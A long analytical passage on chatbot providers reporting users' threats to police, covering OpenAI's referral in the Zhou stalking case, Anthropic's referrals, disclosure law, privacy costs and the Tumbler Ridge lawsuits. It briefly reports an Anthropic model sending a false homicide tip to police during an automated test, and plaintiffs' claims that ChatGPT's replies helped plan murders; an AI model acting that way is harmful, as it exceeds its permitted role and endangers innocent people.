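He was also harassing the woman directly. When she blocked him, he contacted her from phone numbers generated by apps. 世界新聞網's *華男意圖強姦、殺害前女友 AI向警局透露犯罪計畫*, a Chinese-language report drawing on Florida's Sun Sentinel, describes an anonymous threat of rape on her birthday and a text naming the community centre where she was just then. She kept screenshots but did not go to the police because she feared he would become more dangerous.

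The FBI contacted the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office six days before the arrest and gave it two months of Zhou's chat history, according to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*. Deputies visited the woman to check on her safety, and she showed them the screenshots. La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida que usó ChatGPT* reports that detectives then compared the chats with the anonymous texts. Zhou had told ChatGPT he had sent her photographs of guns, zip ties and latex gloves, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder*.

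The two sets of messages were much stronger evidence together, because the chats helped to show who had sent the anonymous texts, and the texts showed that Zhou was doing more than fantasising in private. The screenshots might have supported a stalking charge on their own, but the police saw them only because OpenAI's report led them to her.

Prosecutors charged Zhou with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a communications device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August, in a deal the judge accepted partly because the woman had agreed to it. The judge gave him eight years' probation and withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no felony conviction. He must wear an electronic monitor for the first two years, get treatment, and stay away from guns and from the woman.

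Zhou's lawyer said that his client owned no firearms, despite what he had told ChatGPT, and had been going through a mental health episode. If Zhou had no guns, he may have been unable to carry out the shooting he described, but OpenAI had no way to check. The report was still not a false positive, because he was stalking her whether or not he would have shot her. The case is less useful for deciding what police should do about someone who has only typed threats into a chatbot.

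By contrast, the woman known as Jane Doe, who is suing OpenAI over a different stalker, says she warned the company herself and it left the man's account open. After she sued, OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. One successful referral is therefore weak evidence of how reliably OpenAI protects people who are being stalked.

### How long the report took

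The published accounts of Zhou's case give no date for the first flag, the first human review or OpenAI's call to the FBI. The sheriff's office received the chats around 23 May, and 世界新聞網 reports that the messages continued into May. OpenAI must therefore have handed over at least some of the chats that month, though it could have made its first report earlier.

Most of the two months could have gone by before a classifier flagged anything, while the flag waited for a reviewer, or after the FBI received a report. IBTimes UK's account suggests that Zhou set his end-of-month deadline in March. If he did, the deadline passed more than seven weeks before the sheriff's office heard of him. OpenAI could publish the dates of the flag, the review and the report without revealing anything more about either person, and readers could then judge whether the system worked quickly or the woman was lucky.

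### Disclosure without a warrant

American police normally need a warrant to get someone's chats. A judge issues one if there is probable cause to believe the records contain evidence of a crime, and the warrant describes what the provider must hand over. In its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing the content of conversations to US police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough for details such as a name or payment record.

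Chatbot conversations have no special legal privilege, but OpenAI demands more from the police than NBC Palm Springs (2026) implied when it warned that a confession to a chatbot is "just one subpoena away" from a jury.

An emergency disclosure doesn't require a warrant or subpoena. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally prohibits the providers it covers from giving the content of customers' communications to the government. One exception lets a provider disclose communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may do this whether or not the police have asked, but it doesn't have to.

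A company employee therefore makes a decision that would otherwise fall to a judge. The employee can act within minutes, which may save a life, but hears no argument from the other side and works for a company with its own reputation to protect. The good-faith standard also protects OpenAI when it makes an honest mistake. If it misreads a short story as a murder plan, for example, the author will have difficulty suing over the disclosure.

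The exception is narrower than OpenAI's current referral test because it requires danger of death or serious physical injury rather than just "harm to others". The phrase "without delay" also makes it hard to use for an attack that might happen in ten months. A reviewer who has only the public wording would not know this, though OpenAI's lawyers presumably do.

Congress wrote the Act for email and for businesses that stored or processed other people's data, and courts have not settled how it applies to chatbot conversations. If it doesn't apply, users are protected mainly by OpenAI's promises and any state privacy law that covers the case. A company could also argue that users consented to disclosure by accepting its terms.

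Human review can affect whether police need a warrant to read what a company sends them. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California ruled that an officer had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Under the California court's reasoning, a search without a warrant is easier to defend if officers read only what a company's reviewer has already read. If OpenAI's staff read 20 of Zhou's messages but sent two months' worth, a defence lawyer might have argued that officers needed a warrant to read the rest.

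The deputy who examined the records said they contained Zhou's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer made the same complaint. Leaving out the replies discloses less, but "I'd shoot her" means something different as an answer to "What is the worst thing you've imagined?" than it does unprompted. The police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account for 90 days, renewable once, while they get a warrant for the rest. OpenAI could reasonably include the replies around each threat in its initial disclosure and leave the remainder of the account for the warrant.

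### Why the request figures leave Zhou out

Every six months OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives from governments. The figures for the second half of 2024, the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 show a steep rise. The numbers in brackets are how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data, a count it has published only for the two earlier periods.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
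|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data for 83 per cent of content requests but for only one of ten emergency requests. An officer who claims an emergency has to explain why there is no time for a warrant and how the data would prevent the harm. Some of the other nine requests may have lacked that explanation or named an account that did not exist. OpenAI also has reason to be suspicious, because criminals forge these requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers posing as police. But if any of the nine were genuine, withholding the data may have left someone at risk of harm.

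The table counts cases in which a government approached OpenAI. In Zhou's case OpenAI approached the FBI, so the table doesn't include the report. If the police later served a warrant for his full account, the table would count that as one content request but wouldn't show that OpenAI had started the investigation. We also can't add the 200-odd referrals of the third quarter to the requests to find how many people's chats reached the police, because some people could appear in both.

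OpenAI reports American national security requests separately, and the government allows companies to disclose them only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. The number of reports it makes about child abuse material doesn't show how many users they concern either, because it may submit several about the same user.

### What a report costs in privacy

At least one OpenAI employee presumably read Zhou's account of his breakup before the FBI and the sheriff's office did, and newspapers in several countries have since quoted it. Few people will object to his loss of privacy, but the chats also recorded where his former girlfriend exercised and what she enjoyed doing. Strangers read about her too, though she had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. Any conversation about a relationship includes private details about someone else, and the great majority of these conversations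 lead to no report.

Staff can abuse this kind of access. *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book by two New York Times reporters, says that Facebook fired 52 employees between 2014 and August 2015 for misusing user data, and that some had used it to look up women they were interested in. Those employees had far wider access than OpenAI says its reviewers have, but reviewers of stalking cases still read about the victim's movements, which a stalker would want to know.

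Keeping the chats also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI's usual rule is to delete a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it needs to keep it for security or legal reasons. A flagged chat may well fall under the security exception, and OpenAI has published no limit on how long it can keep chats for that reason. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, even when users had asked for them to be deleted. The order lasted until September.

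A provider can also send the police to the wrong person. It may know an email address and an approximate location, but not who was typing. In 2011 English police arrested Nigel Lang, an innocent man from Sheffield, on suspicion of sharing child abuse images because someone had added an extra digit to an internet address. Location data can also be wrong for years. One American firm assigned millions of internet addresses to a default point on a Kansas farm because it knew only that they were somewhere in the United States, and investigators kept turning up there. Zhou's former girlfriend could confirm who he was, but police have nobody to ask when a user has threatened an unnamed "him".

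Officers may find the right person and still be wrong about the danger. The longest record of such mistakes comes from automated detection of child abuse images. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection at a nurse's request. Google flagged the photos, closed his account and reported him. His email and phone number were also with Google, so the detective could not reach him. Police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

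The mistake happened even though a Google reviewer had looked at those photographs. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained figures suggesting that such mistakes are fairly common. Of 4,192 reports that the American clearing house sent to Irish police in 2020, about a fifth proved to be child abuse material, and more than a tenth were clear false positives, such as pictures of children on a beach. The police kept details of people they had cleared.

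We can't calculate an error rate for threats from these figures, but threats are harder to judge than photographs, so chatbot companies probably make at least as many mistakes per referral. However, they make far fewer referrals, which leaves more time for each one.

Human review also harms people whose conversations no reviewer ever reads, because some of them will stop writing frankly. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Visits had been rising, but they dropped suddenly after the revelations and then kept falling. A chatbot user with a violent thought may have more reason to hold back than those readers did, because reading an encyclopaedia is legal and fairly impersonal.

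Zhou doesn't seem to have held back in what he told ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, Berrien writes that Zhou thought he was venting privately, although OpenAI had announced more than six months earlier that it might report threats to police. Perhaps he had never heard of the policy, or was too angry to care. A warning has the wrong effect if it doesn't influence people like him but stops a woman from talking about how much she hates her violent husband.

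### The civil-liberties case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, spent years grading technology companies on whether they required a warrant before handing over content, told users about government demands and published how many they received. OpenAI's policy on government requests does fairly well by those standards, but a company can satisfy much of what civil-liberties groups have asked for and still volunteer a user's conversations. OpenAI's warrant requirement does not apply to an emergency report, its promise of notice covers only government demands, and its half-yearly figures leave out referrals.

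EFF also worries that monitoring will spread. When Apple proposed in 2021 to check photos on people's phones for known child abuse images, EFF objected that governments would demand searches for other material once the system existed. Apple later abandoned the plan. OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support, because the company loosened its referral test within months of announcing it. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but there will usually be a good reason to expand monitoring.

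The best reply is that Zhou's former girlfriend had rights too. She was too frightened to report him, and a rule that kept his chats private would have left her in danger without help. This argument justifies reporting a man who names a victim, a place and a deadline, but it is much weaker as a justification for reading thousands of harmless conversations to find him. A company that relies on this argument should be able to say how many it read.

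### Altman's comparison with doctors and lawyers

In a September 2025 post, Sam Altman repeated his call for chatbot conversations to be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He said OpenAI was developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees, with some exceptions. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and people might review the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and society-wide harm such as a massive cyberattack.

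Zhou clearly falls within those exceptions, which resemble the ones professionals already have. For example, the American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the threat is discovered. A lawyer learns of it because her client chooses to tell her, and no one at the firm has to listen to every other client to check for danger. OpenAI can find such threats only by having software scan conversations on a very large scale. A licensing body can also discipline a lawyer who carelessly betrays a client.

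Legal privilege would also protect users less than Altman's argument might suggest, because it mainly prevents courts and litigants from forcing disclosure. It might have protected Zhou's chats from a warrant, but OpenAI gave them to the FBI voluntarily. To cover such cases, a privilege for chatbots would also have to limit what the provider may disclose voluntarily. OpenAI would benefit from a privilege without that limit, since it often receives demands for users' conversations.

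### Which safeguards would help

Limiting access reduces the number of employees who can read about a user's breakup. Access logs can expose a reviewer who opens an account without a reason, but only if somebody checks them, preferably someone outside the review team. These measures don't help a harmless user whom a conscientious reviewer has misunderstood, and they don't require the company to delete chats. The company would also need to publish a deadline for deletion, such as 90 days after a reviewer dismisses the flag.

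Deciding when to tell the user is harder. OpenAI promises to tell users before it answers a government demand, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency when telling the user could endanger someone. Warning Zhou before the police reached his former girlfriend could have put her in serious danger. But OpenAI could notify users several months after a referral, unless the police gave a reason to wait longer. Otherwise, a harmless person might never learn why officers had come to their house.

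Notifying users lets them appeal. If an appeal succeeded, OpenAI could send the police a correction and ask them to attach it to any record they hold. The case of the father in San Francisco shows that an appeal also needs someone with the authority to admit a mistake, since even a police decision in his favour did not persuade Google.

None of this helps if officers go to the wrong house. OpenAI should tell the police how it identified the user and how sure it is, so that they know when to check before visiting. The police will do most of the checking, since they can compare names, addresses and earlier complaints.

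An outside auditor could test whether OpenAI follows its own rules by examining a sample of bans, referrals and dismissed flags, and checking that the company has deleted what it promised to delete. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary published the *Transparency Report 2025* under that law. But the company writes the report itself, and an error rate for moderation as a whole could hide a poor record on threats.

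The auditor would have to read some of the conversations, so one more stranger would see them. Removing names would help a little, although a story like Zhou's is easy to recognise without them. A sample of a few hundred cases a year would expose few people and could still reveal a common mistake. Users deciding what to tell ChatGPT would then have better evidence than OpenAI's word and the cases newspapers report.

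## Anthropic's two reports to police and the rules of other providers

Anthropic reported two Claude users to American police within six weeks in August and September 2026. One had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other a sheriff's office in Florida. In November it reported a third user, in South Korea, who had threatened to bomb its headquarters. OpenAI has published a test for when to make such reports. Anthropic has published several descriptions of when it may disclose a user's data, and they don't quite match.

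### San Francisco: four days and no transcript

On the afternoon of Friday 14 August, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, obtained the police report. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a commentary that draws on the Standard's story, reports that Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic also banned the account. A spokesperson told the Standard that this was its "safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

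Almost four days is a long time to wait before telling police about a message that mentions a rifle and names a victim. The weekend may explain the delay, but Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The chat reviewers may have warned the security team on Friday, so that Amodei had some protection while the company decided what to tell police. Or perhaps nobody opened the flagged chat until Monday. If the man had threatened a former colleague instead, that person would have had no guards during the delay.

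The police never saw the man's messages because Anthropic refused to show them, citing an internal policy, according to a finding by the Standard that Boguslaw cites in The American Prospect. Anthropic told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The published extract from the chat names only Amodei. The man may well have written more, but officers had no way to check whether Anthropic's summary was fair.

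Refusing to hand over chats without a warrant is usually good for users. In this case, the refusal left the man accused of planning a massacre while the company he had supposedly threatened held the evidence for and against him.

### Florida: a threat in a "diary"

At 5.10 a.m. on Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right now. At 1.07 the next morning she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, takes both messages from coverage of the arrest report. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company alerted law enforcement.

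Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* reports a felony charge dated 30 September in the court records, about four days after the first message. The published accounts don't give the time of Anthropic's report.

She could still use Claude when she sent the second message, 20 hours after the first. Either the reviewers had read the first message and chosen not to ban her, which let them learn about the gun, or they had left a threat to attack immediately unread for most of a day. Choosing not to ban her would have been a sensible exception to the company's usual practice of banning such accounts, provided that somebody had already called the sheriff.

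The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She also denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's Polish report *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. She faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. A court had scheduled her arraignment for 2 November.

Her case may depend on who could read the chat. The Florida law prosecutors charged her under covers a written threat only if the writer sends or posts it in a way that lets somebody else see it. It presumably wouldn't cover a paper diary in a locked drawer. Claude is not a person, but prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's human reviewers were able to see the chat and that a user who accepts the company's terms knows somebody may read her messages. The defence could reply that she wasn't addressing the reviewers and didn't expect them to see what she wrote. If the prosecution's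 interpretation is right, a private outburst can become a crime partly because the provider monitors chats.

Darren Zhou, the stalker whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, pleaded guilty under the same law, so no court had to decide whether his chats alone would have been enough to convict him. He had also sent threats directly to his victim.

### South Korea: a search that found nothing

On 24 November a man in his 40s, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up. He also said he would send the explosives as cargo, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026), which cites the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which passed them to South Korean police. The police traced his internet address to a flat in Namyangju, near Seoul.

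Officers searched the man's flat on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police also sent a tactical unit "in case of an emergency". They found no explosives, accepted that he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and decided that he was not dangerous. If they were right, the Anthropic referral that led to the search was a false positive.

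IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately. If so, passing the case between two countries and finding the man would have taken most of the eight days before the search. A parcel could have reached California in that time, so even a prompt referral may be too slow to stop someone abroad.

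It isn't clear whether Anthropic included Claude's replies, which the man said had made him angry.

The police ended their search at the scene but were still considering whether they could charge him. As in Florida, charging him is difficult because he wrote the threat to a chatbot and did not post it publicly. Unlike the Florida woman, he was in a sense writing to his target, because he threatened Anthropic, which runs Claude.

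Anthropic may have made other referrals. Police arrested a 22-year-old man in San Antonio, Texas, after a tip from the FBI about queries made on 11 August in "an Anthropic AI chat", according to Tom's Hardware. The queries concerned a shooting at a nearby primary school. Bail was $250,000, according to WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026). Neither account establishes how the FBI learned of the chat. Anthropic is an obvious possibility, but a friend who saw the screen could also have reported him.

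### What Anthropic's rules allow

Anthropic's review procedure is much like OpenAI's. Under its 2025 privacy guidance, only designated members of its trust and safety team could read flagged conversations, and only where their work required it. The company has not said publicly who approves a referral or how quickly reviewers must open a flag.

The same guidance let Anthropic keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The difference could matter to someone flagged by mistake. If a novelist's chapter received a high score for violence, Anthropic might still have the score five years later but not the chapter, and a reviewer could not tell from the score alone that the flag was an error.

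Anthropic describes when it may disclose data in at least three ways. The privacy policy quoted by Tom's Hardware took effect on 10 September 2026, between the first two referrals. It allows Anthropic to disclose information if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Anthropic's report on government requests for late 2025 uses a narrower standard for emergencies, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". A support page quoted by Dellinger refers to an emergency that may lead to "imminent physical harm or death" and that prompt disclosure might prevent.

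A threat to burn down an empty warehouse next month could meet the first standard but not the second or third. This may be because the second and third mainly concern requests from governments. But a user who reads the support page could reasonably conclude that Anthropic discloses chats only when someone is in immediate physical danger, although the privacy policy allows disclosure in more cases.

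These set out what Anthropic may do, but none sets a threshold that a case must meet before the company reports it, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether to report a threat. Brinsa found no published threshold behind either of the American referrals, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* notes that the company has not explained its criteria for the Korean one. Anthropic may have detailed internal criteria, but outsiders can't judge whether it followed them.

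Anthropic's published figures don't show how often it refers users to police either. It counted no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025, but that count, like OpenAI's, excludes the company's own referrals. All three known cases would be missing from the equivalent figures for 2026.

A report from Claude could also reach the police without going through a reviewer. Freedom Bunker reports that in July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police during an automated test, and that the company told them about it 81 days later. No user was involved, and the incident was unrelated to chat monitoring. It is still a good reason to have a person check reports before they go to the police, since a reviewer would presumably have recognized the tip as false.

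### When the provider is the target

Two of the three known referrals concerned threats to Anthropic, but this doesn't prove that the company treats such threats more seriously than others. People who are angry with a chatbot are likely to threaten the company that makes it, and newspapers are more likely to cover a threat against a famous chief executive than one against a private individual. There may be many referrals that nobody has reported on.

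Anthropic also has good reason to fear violence. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five days later, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". In June an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund, and could not get a reply from a human, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic's security staff reported him to police. A shopkeeper would also report such a message, and would not be accused of a conflict of interest for doing so.

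Unlike a shopkeeper, Anthropic monitors millions of private conversations, and its reviewers may know the people a user threatens. If they miss a real threat, a colleague could die, whereas a mistaken report harms a stranger. They might therefore report a weak threat against Amodei that they would dismiss if it named the head of a bank. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects the pressure to report users to increase, according to remarks in the Standard quoted by Common Dreams. He sympathises with the companies, which could be liable for a crime they failed to report, but thinks that as public hatred of them grows, they will report users who "shouldn't be targeted at all".

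Anthropic tracks worrying behaviour through what it calls a "person-of-interest process". A spokesman told the Journal that its security team was already following several people involved in incidents it reported to police. Boguslaw found an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose duties include investigating threats such as terrorism, crime and "activism". He argues that the company is building a system to monitor its opponents.

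The evidence for that is mixed. In the clearest example he gives, a contractor warned Anthropic that a protest had been moved earlier, and the company took an executive in through a service entrance. That is ordinary security work, and nothing in his article shows that the security team reads activists' chats with Claude. But Anthropic has not said publicly whether it keeps such chats from that team, so a campaigner who uses Claude to draft a leaflet against the company can't tell whether an angry sentence might put her on a list.

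The conflict of interest gives Anthropic a reason to seek a second opinion on threats, though not to ignore them. Before referring a case to police, it could give a second reviewer the conversation with Anthropic's and Amodei's names replaced by those of an unrelated company and its chief executive. If the second reviewer would not refer the case, the first may have been influenced by who the target was. This wouldn't work for every chat, because some users discuss Claude at length, which would reveal the company. It also shouldn't delay a call about someone already on his way to the building. An outside reviewer would be more independent, but one more person would read the chat.

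Sending the police the actual messages would also help. In San Francisco, Anthropic was the likely victim and the only witness, and it also judged how serious the threat was. It asked officers to rely on its account. The company was more open in the Korean case, where the FBI received the messages. It has either changed its policy since August or makes exceptions to it.

### Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI

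Other chatbot providers have rules on the same points, but most of these rules are scattered across privacy policies and general rules for social media. The table shows some of what four companies had published by 2025, and they may have changed their rules since. Where the table has a dash, the company may still have a rule or practice on that point.

| | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) | Character.AI | xAI (Grok) |
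|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers, including contractors, read some chats | Review of chats may be automated or manual | – | Authorised staff may read some chats |
| Threats to others | May give authorities data to prevent death or serious physical harm | Works with police over a genuine risk of physical harm | – | – |
| Self-harm | Emergency rules also cover suicide prevention | Chatbot directs teenagers to expert help | Pop-up message directs users to a suicide helpline | – |
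| Retention | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | As long as the company needs the data | – | Deleted chats normally removed within 30 days |
| Published counts | Government requests, for the whole company | Government requests, for the whole company | – | – |

Google uses human review partly to improve Gemini, so a reviewer may read a chat that no safety system has flagged. Google separates the reviewed copy from the user's account and keeps it even if the user deletes the chat. The separation protects the user's privacy, but it could make it harder to act on a threat that a reviewer finds.

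Google gives bomb threats and school shootings as examples of emergencies, but the passage is mainly about answering government requests. It doesn't establish how often Google would report a Gemini user on its own initiative, or by what standard. Google's examples also include suicide prevention, whereas OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police.

Meta wrote its rule on physical harm for posts and messages on its social networks, where a threat usually has an audience or a recipient. A reviewer who applies it to Meta AI has to decide whether a threat is genuine when the user has told only a chatbot. Meta's figures for government requests wouldn't show how often that happens, because they combine all its services and count only cases where a government asked first.

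## Lawsuits and laws that could make reporting a duty

OpenAI's privacy terms allowed it to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker to police but did not require it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia are now arguing in a California court that the law did require it to. If they succeed, a provider that reads a dangerous conversation may have to do more than ban the user.

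### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven suits on behalf of victims followed in April, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 on 2 September. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for those 30 suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district filed their own suit on 21 September. By November, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco had 41 suits before her.

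Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that British Columbia accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and supplying a defective product. The province wants safety changes to ChatGPT and money, including the cost of replacing the school, which never reopened.

The suits make two separate complaints, one of which is about ChatGPT's replies. Jay Edelson, who represents the families, told The Straits Times (*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026) that this was not like typing a question about guns into Google, because the chatbot "is helping plan murders". The province also criticises OpenAI for instructing ChatGPT, in its model guidelines, to "assume best intentions".

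The other complaint is about two employees who, the plaintiffs claim, reviewed the account, thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI took on a duty to warn by flagging the account, reading it and reaching that conclusion.

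American law doesn't normally require people to warn a stranger about a crime that someone else may commit, even if they overhear a murder plot in a bar. But people who start to protect others and do it carelessly can be liable, usually only if their carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on their help.

Nobody at the school knew that OpenAI was reading the chats, so nobody there could have relied on that monitoring. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban increased the danger by warning Van Rootselaar and no one else. They would then have to show that people were worse off than if OpenAI had never looked at the account, which is difficult because she soon opened another account and continued using the chatbot.

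### Therapists and the Tarasoff rule

A second exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, invokes this exception, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, and that OpenAI therefore had a therapist's duty to protect people she threatened.

That duty comes from a killing in Berkeley, California, in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar had told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

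Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist has a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

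The psychologist had already reported the patient to police, which is what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done. Tarasoff was still killed, so such a report can fail even when it comes from a professional who knows the patient and can answer officers' questions.

California has since narrowed the rule. In 1980 its supreme court found that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill a child there, because there was no identifiable victim. Under a 1985 state law, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

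The requirement of an identifiable victim may be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs than whether ChatGPT resembles a therapist. OpenAI says none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). She reportedly named a real shopping mall, but its shoppers hardly count as identifiable individuals, and she attacked somewhere else. Darren Zhou's former girlfriend, whom he threatened by the end of the month, would easily fit the rule. So might Jane Doe, who says OpenAI restored her stalker's account after a review.

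In response to Stacey, OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports the same defence. OpenAI is surely right about the statute, but the court created the duty nine years before the statute, based on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and judges could recognise another such relationship. Altman has also weakened his company's position by asking for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy that therapy has, because that privacy comes with a duty on therapists to break it.

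The comparison is weaker when it comes to who would carry out the duty, because no one at OpenAI has both a therapist's relationship with the person and the authority to act. A therapist has usually met the patient several times. She can ask whether he means what he said, notice that he has stopped sleeping, see him again or try to get him into hospital. OpenAI's reviewer has only the transcript. ChatGPT can ask questions, and its conversations may contain more evidence of the user's moods than anyone else has, but it cannot decide to call the police.

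A court that imposed the duty anyway would need a standard for judging the reviewer. It could judge a therapist by the profession's training, licensing and textbooks, but reviewers have little besides their employer's policy. A jury might therefore end up deciding whether OpenAI followed its own rules, which would give providers a good reason to write vaguer rules.

Psychiatrists told the California court that they could not reliably predict violence. The court thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings, which may well be true for a therapist with 50 patients. But a company with about a billion weekly users that made the same proportion of mistakes could send police to thousands of harmless people.

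### OpenAI's other defences

OpenAI also argues that the free speech protections of the US First Amendment cover conversations with AI chatbots, as they cover books and video games. This could be a serious answer to the complaint about ChatGPT's replies, but it is much less convincing against the complaint about the reviewers, because deciding not to call the police isn't speech.

The company answers the defective-product claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a tangible product. It adds that Van Rootselaar's use of the service fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The drop may mean ChatGPT mattered less to her as the attack approached, which fits the FBI's claim that she was by then talking every day on Discord to someone who was helping her. It may also mean that she had settled on a plan and had less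 to ask.

OpenAI also wants the lawsuits heard in Canada. In a 2 September motion quoted in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), it argued that a California court cannot summon the police officers, mental health workers and school officials who dealt with Van Rootselaar, because they are in British Columbia. Their evidence would matter because OpenAI will probably argue that they knew more about her than it did. The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs in British Columbia.

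Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" to say that Chris Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators report to him. Internal emails and testimony could settle this if the cases go ahead.

### The order to open the chats

None of the 41 cases has gone to trial. On 17 December, Corley was due to hear the motion to move them to Canada. OpenAI's 18 November motion to dismiss them was also pending before her.

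She has already rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, ordering most of the material into the public record on 3 December. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of operational advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Unredacted versions of the complaints were due on 8 December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the parties then had to agree on what to black out in the complete logs. The province and school district said the logs contained more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. OpenAI's figure of 10,000 may count only the user's messages.

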